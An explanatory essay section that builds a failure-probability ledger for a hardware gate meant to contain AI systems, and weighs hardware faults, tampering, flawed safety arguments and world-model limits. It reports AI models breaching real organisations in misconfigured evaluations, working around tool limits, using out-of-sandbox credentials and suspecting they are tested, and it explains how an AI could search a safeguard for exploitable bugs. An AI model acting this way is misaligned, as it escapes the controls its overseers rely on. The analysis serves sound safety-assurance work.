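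Below, "measured" means somebody counted failures, "argued" means the value follows from a model, and "guessed" means the value is somebody's belief. Each value is about the smallest that the evidence on aircraft, chips and proofs can support.

| How the gate could fail | Value | Source of the value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 10⁻⁸ | Three of the five processors are silently defective, at 1 in 1,000 each | Measured rate, argued independence |
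| Shared causes | 10⁻⁵ | A shared cause accounts for 1% of a single processor's failures | Measured, but mostly on pumps, valves and diesel generators |
| Design bugs | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 FIT from the lower of two errata curves, with monthly tests | Argued |
| Tampering | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | A 1% chance of an attempt, and 3 of 40 altered circuits missed | Guessed attempt, measured inspection |
| Wrong specification | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Rushby's figures for a badly formalised requirement and for a missing part of the system | Guessed |
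| Unsound proof | 10⁻⁵ | Rushby's figure for a false theorem | Guessed |
| Total | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | | |

The first row is cautious in one way, because it counts a defective processor as always wrong when such a processor gives wrong results only occasionally. The tampering row is the least reliable. No evidence supports the 1%, and the inspection figure comes from randomly chosen circuit changes, whereas a skilled attacker would not choose changes at random. Nearly 99% of the total comes from rows that contain a guess.

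The number of processors shows where better hardware stops helping:

| Processors | Random faults and shared causes | Total for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.75 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.72 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.72 × 10⁻⁴ |

Using three processors instead of one halves the total, but using five instead of three lowers it by only 0.3%. Chips with no faults or design bugs would lower the five-processor total from 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁴. Even if the tampering risk were zero, the first three rows would make up only about 5% of the remaining total.

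The total is the probability that the gate fails if something tests it. To compare it with a yearly target, an assessor also has to estimate how likely a catastrophic attempt is each year. Meeting a target of 10⁻⁶ a year would require that chance to be at most about 1 in 1,000. Estimates of the underlying danger vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes figures for the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to 99.99%, and also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls such estimates "a wild guess".

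### Where real safeguards have failed

Incidents at Anthropic offer some evidence about which rows matter most. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from that letter. Neither explanation involves a hardware failure. A misconfiguration would belong in the ledger's row for a wrong specification, which includes parts of the system that the analysis missed, while misaligned goals would raise the chance that a model actually tries to defeat a safeguard.

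Three incidents are a small sample, though. Even if they were independent and none had a hardware cause, they would show with 95% confidence only that hardware causes less than 63% of such incidents. Silent hardware faults are also harder to notice than network breaches.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A numerical budget can be wrong as a whole, and Ord and colleagues explain why this matters most when the total probability of failure is very small. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk in that case, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for a mistaken assurance argument.

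Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate, but the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York ran for five years on a safety report with a gap in its argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. A corrected analysis still found a very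 low risk.

Longer calculations are more likely to contain an error. The collider analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, but it needed about 30 steps, and a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A physicist at CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the risk that anyone can rule out depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

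For the gate, suppose the whole ledger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed safeguard fails one time in ten. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the total, more than eight times the sum of the first three rows. A budget limiting those rows to 10⁻⁹ would make no practical difference to the total.

Ord and colleagues do not regard this as hopeless, because a second independent argument can cover the cases in which the first one fails. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three arguments in sequence: that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate, that one which did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and that stable neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A second safeguard that worked on a different principle would play the same role for the gate, but a second gate built from the same specification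 would not.

*Assurance 2.0* addresses part of the problem by requiring each step of an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the evidence supports every premise. For the ledger, this means showing that the gate works whenever none of the six failures has occurred. If an assessor could show only that the six probably cover every way the gate can fail, the ledger would need a seventh row for any failures they leave out.

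### Modelling the world

Someone could trick an authorised person into signing a harmful message, and the gate would pass it as its specification requires. Covering that case requires a model of people as well as circuits. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anyone can obtain. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the related point that probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the possible events.

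Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per second, a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ steps. For this bound to stay above 99.9% for a year, ε would have to be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

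This formula suits errors that arise by chance at each step. A model that omits an entire route to harm is wrong in the same way at every step, and a shorter run does not help much if an AI system knows about that route. Such an omission needs a single probability for the whole model, as a design bug does.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then people can build sufficiently accurate models of the world. But the AI system needs to model only one route to catastrophe that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every route. Their stronger reply is that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that others can check them.

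### Exposure that is not random

The ledger's hardware values also assume that dangerous conditions occur independently of the AI system's plans, but a capable system might look for them. Suppose a processor bug makes the gate pass one unsigned message in a billion. If ten unsigned messages arrive each day by accident, the bug will let one through about every 270,000 years. An AI system that sent 10,000 varied messages a second would find the bug in about 28 hours, and one that had read the processor's errata might need only one message.

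Some rows are easier to justify than others. A proof covers every message, so it holds no matter who chooses the messages, which is the best reason to use proof against an intelligent opponent. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. An AI system also can't control where cosmic rays strike. It could try to flip bits by hammering memory, but only if its code ran on the gate's own computers. Engineers can therefore reduce the exposure by running the gate on separate hardware and having it close after a few rejected messages.

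There is evidence that models sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models that used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool, and others that reached data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the July incidents. In a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Most of those scenarios had no other solution, so the test measures what models do when an escape is available, not whether they can find a hardware bug.

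Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also expressed more often than any other recent Claude model a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% may overstate the improvement.

### What an imperfect budget can do

Despite these objections, the ledger is useful for deciding where to spend money. Even if its figures for random faults, shared causes and design bugs were all ten times too low, the corrected figures would make up only 11% of the total. A developer with five processors should therefore spend the next euro on guarding the chips or reviewing the specification, regardless of which rival target is right.

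Assessors can also find where they disagree more easily if they use numbers. Suppose two assessors both rate the gate's risk as "low", but one puts the chance of a tampering attempt at 1% a year and the other at 50%. Their totals are about 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁻², and the difference comes from a single row, which they can then discuss. If they had used only words, they might never have noticed the disagreement.

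*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers more generally. It argues that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials, and that decision-makers have to use imprecise, contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. This argument is much weaker if the numbers aren't good enough to rank the options. A commenter on *quantitative ai risk assessment a starting point* doubts that AI risk estimates are good enough, because they depend mostly on expert guesses, whereas nuclear risk assessment relies heavily on models.

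A developer could avoid the dispute over targets by requiring that random faults, shared causes and design bugs together contribute no more than a tenth of the safeguard's total failure probability. For the gate, that limit is about 10⁻⁴. Three processors contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and pass easily, while a single processor contributes 10⁻³ and fails. These results would hold even if the guessed rows were wrong by a factor of up to about seven. The rule plays much the same role as the car industry's targets, which also have no absolute significance.

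The rule is too weak to use alone. If the specification had a 50% chance of being wrong, a tenth of the total risk would be about 5%, and a single unchecked processor would meet that limit.
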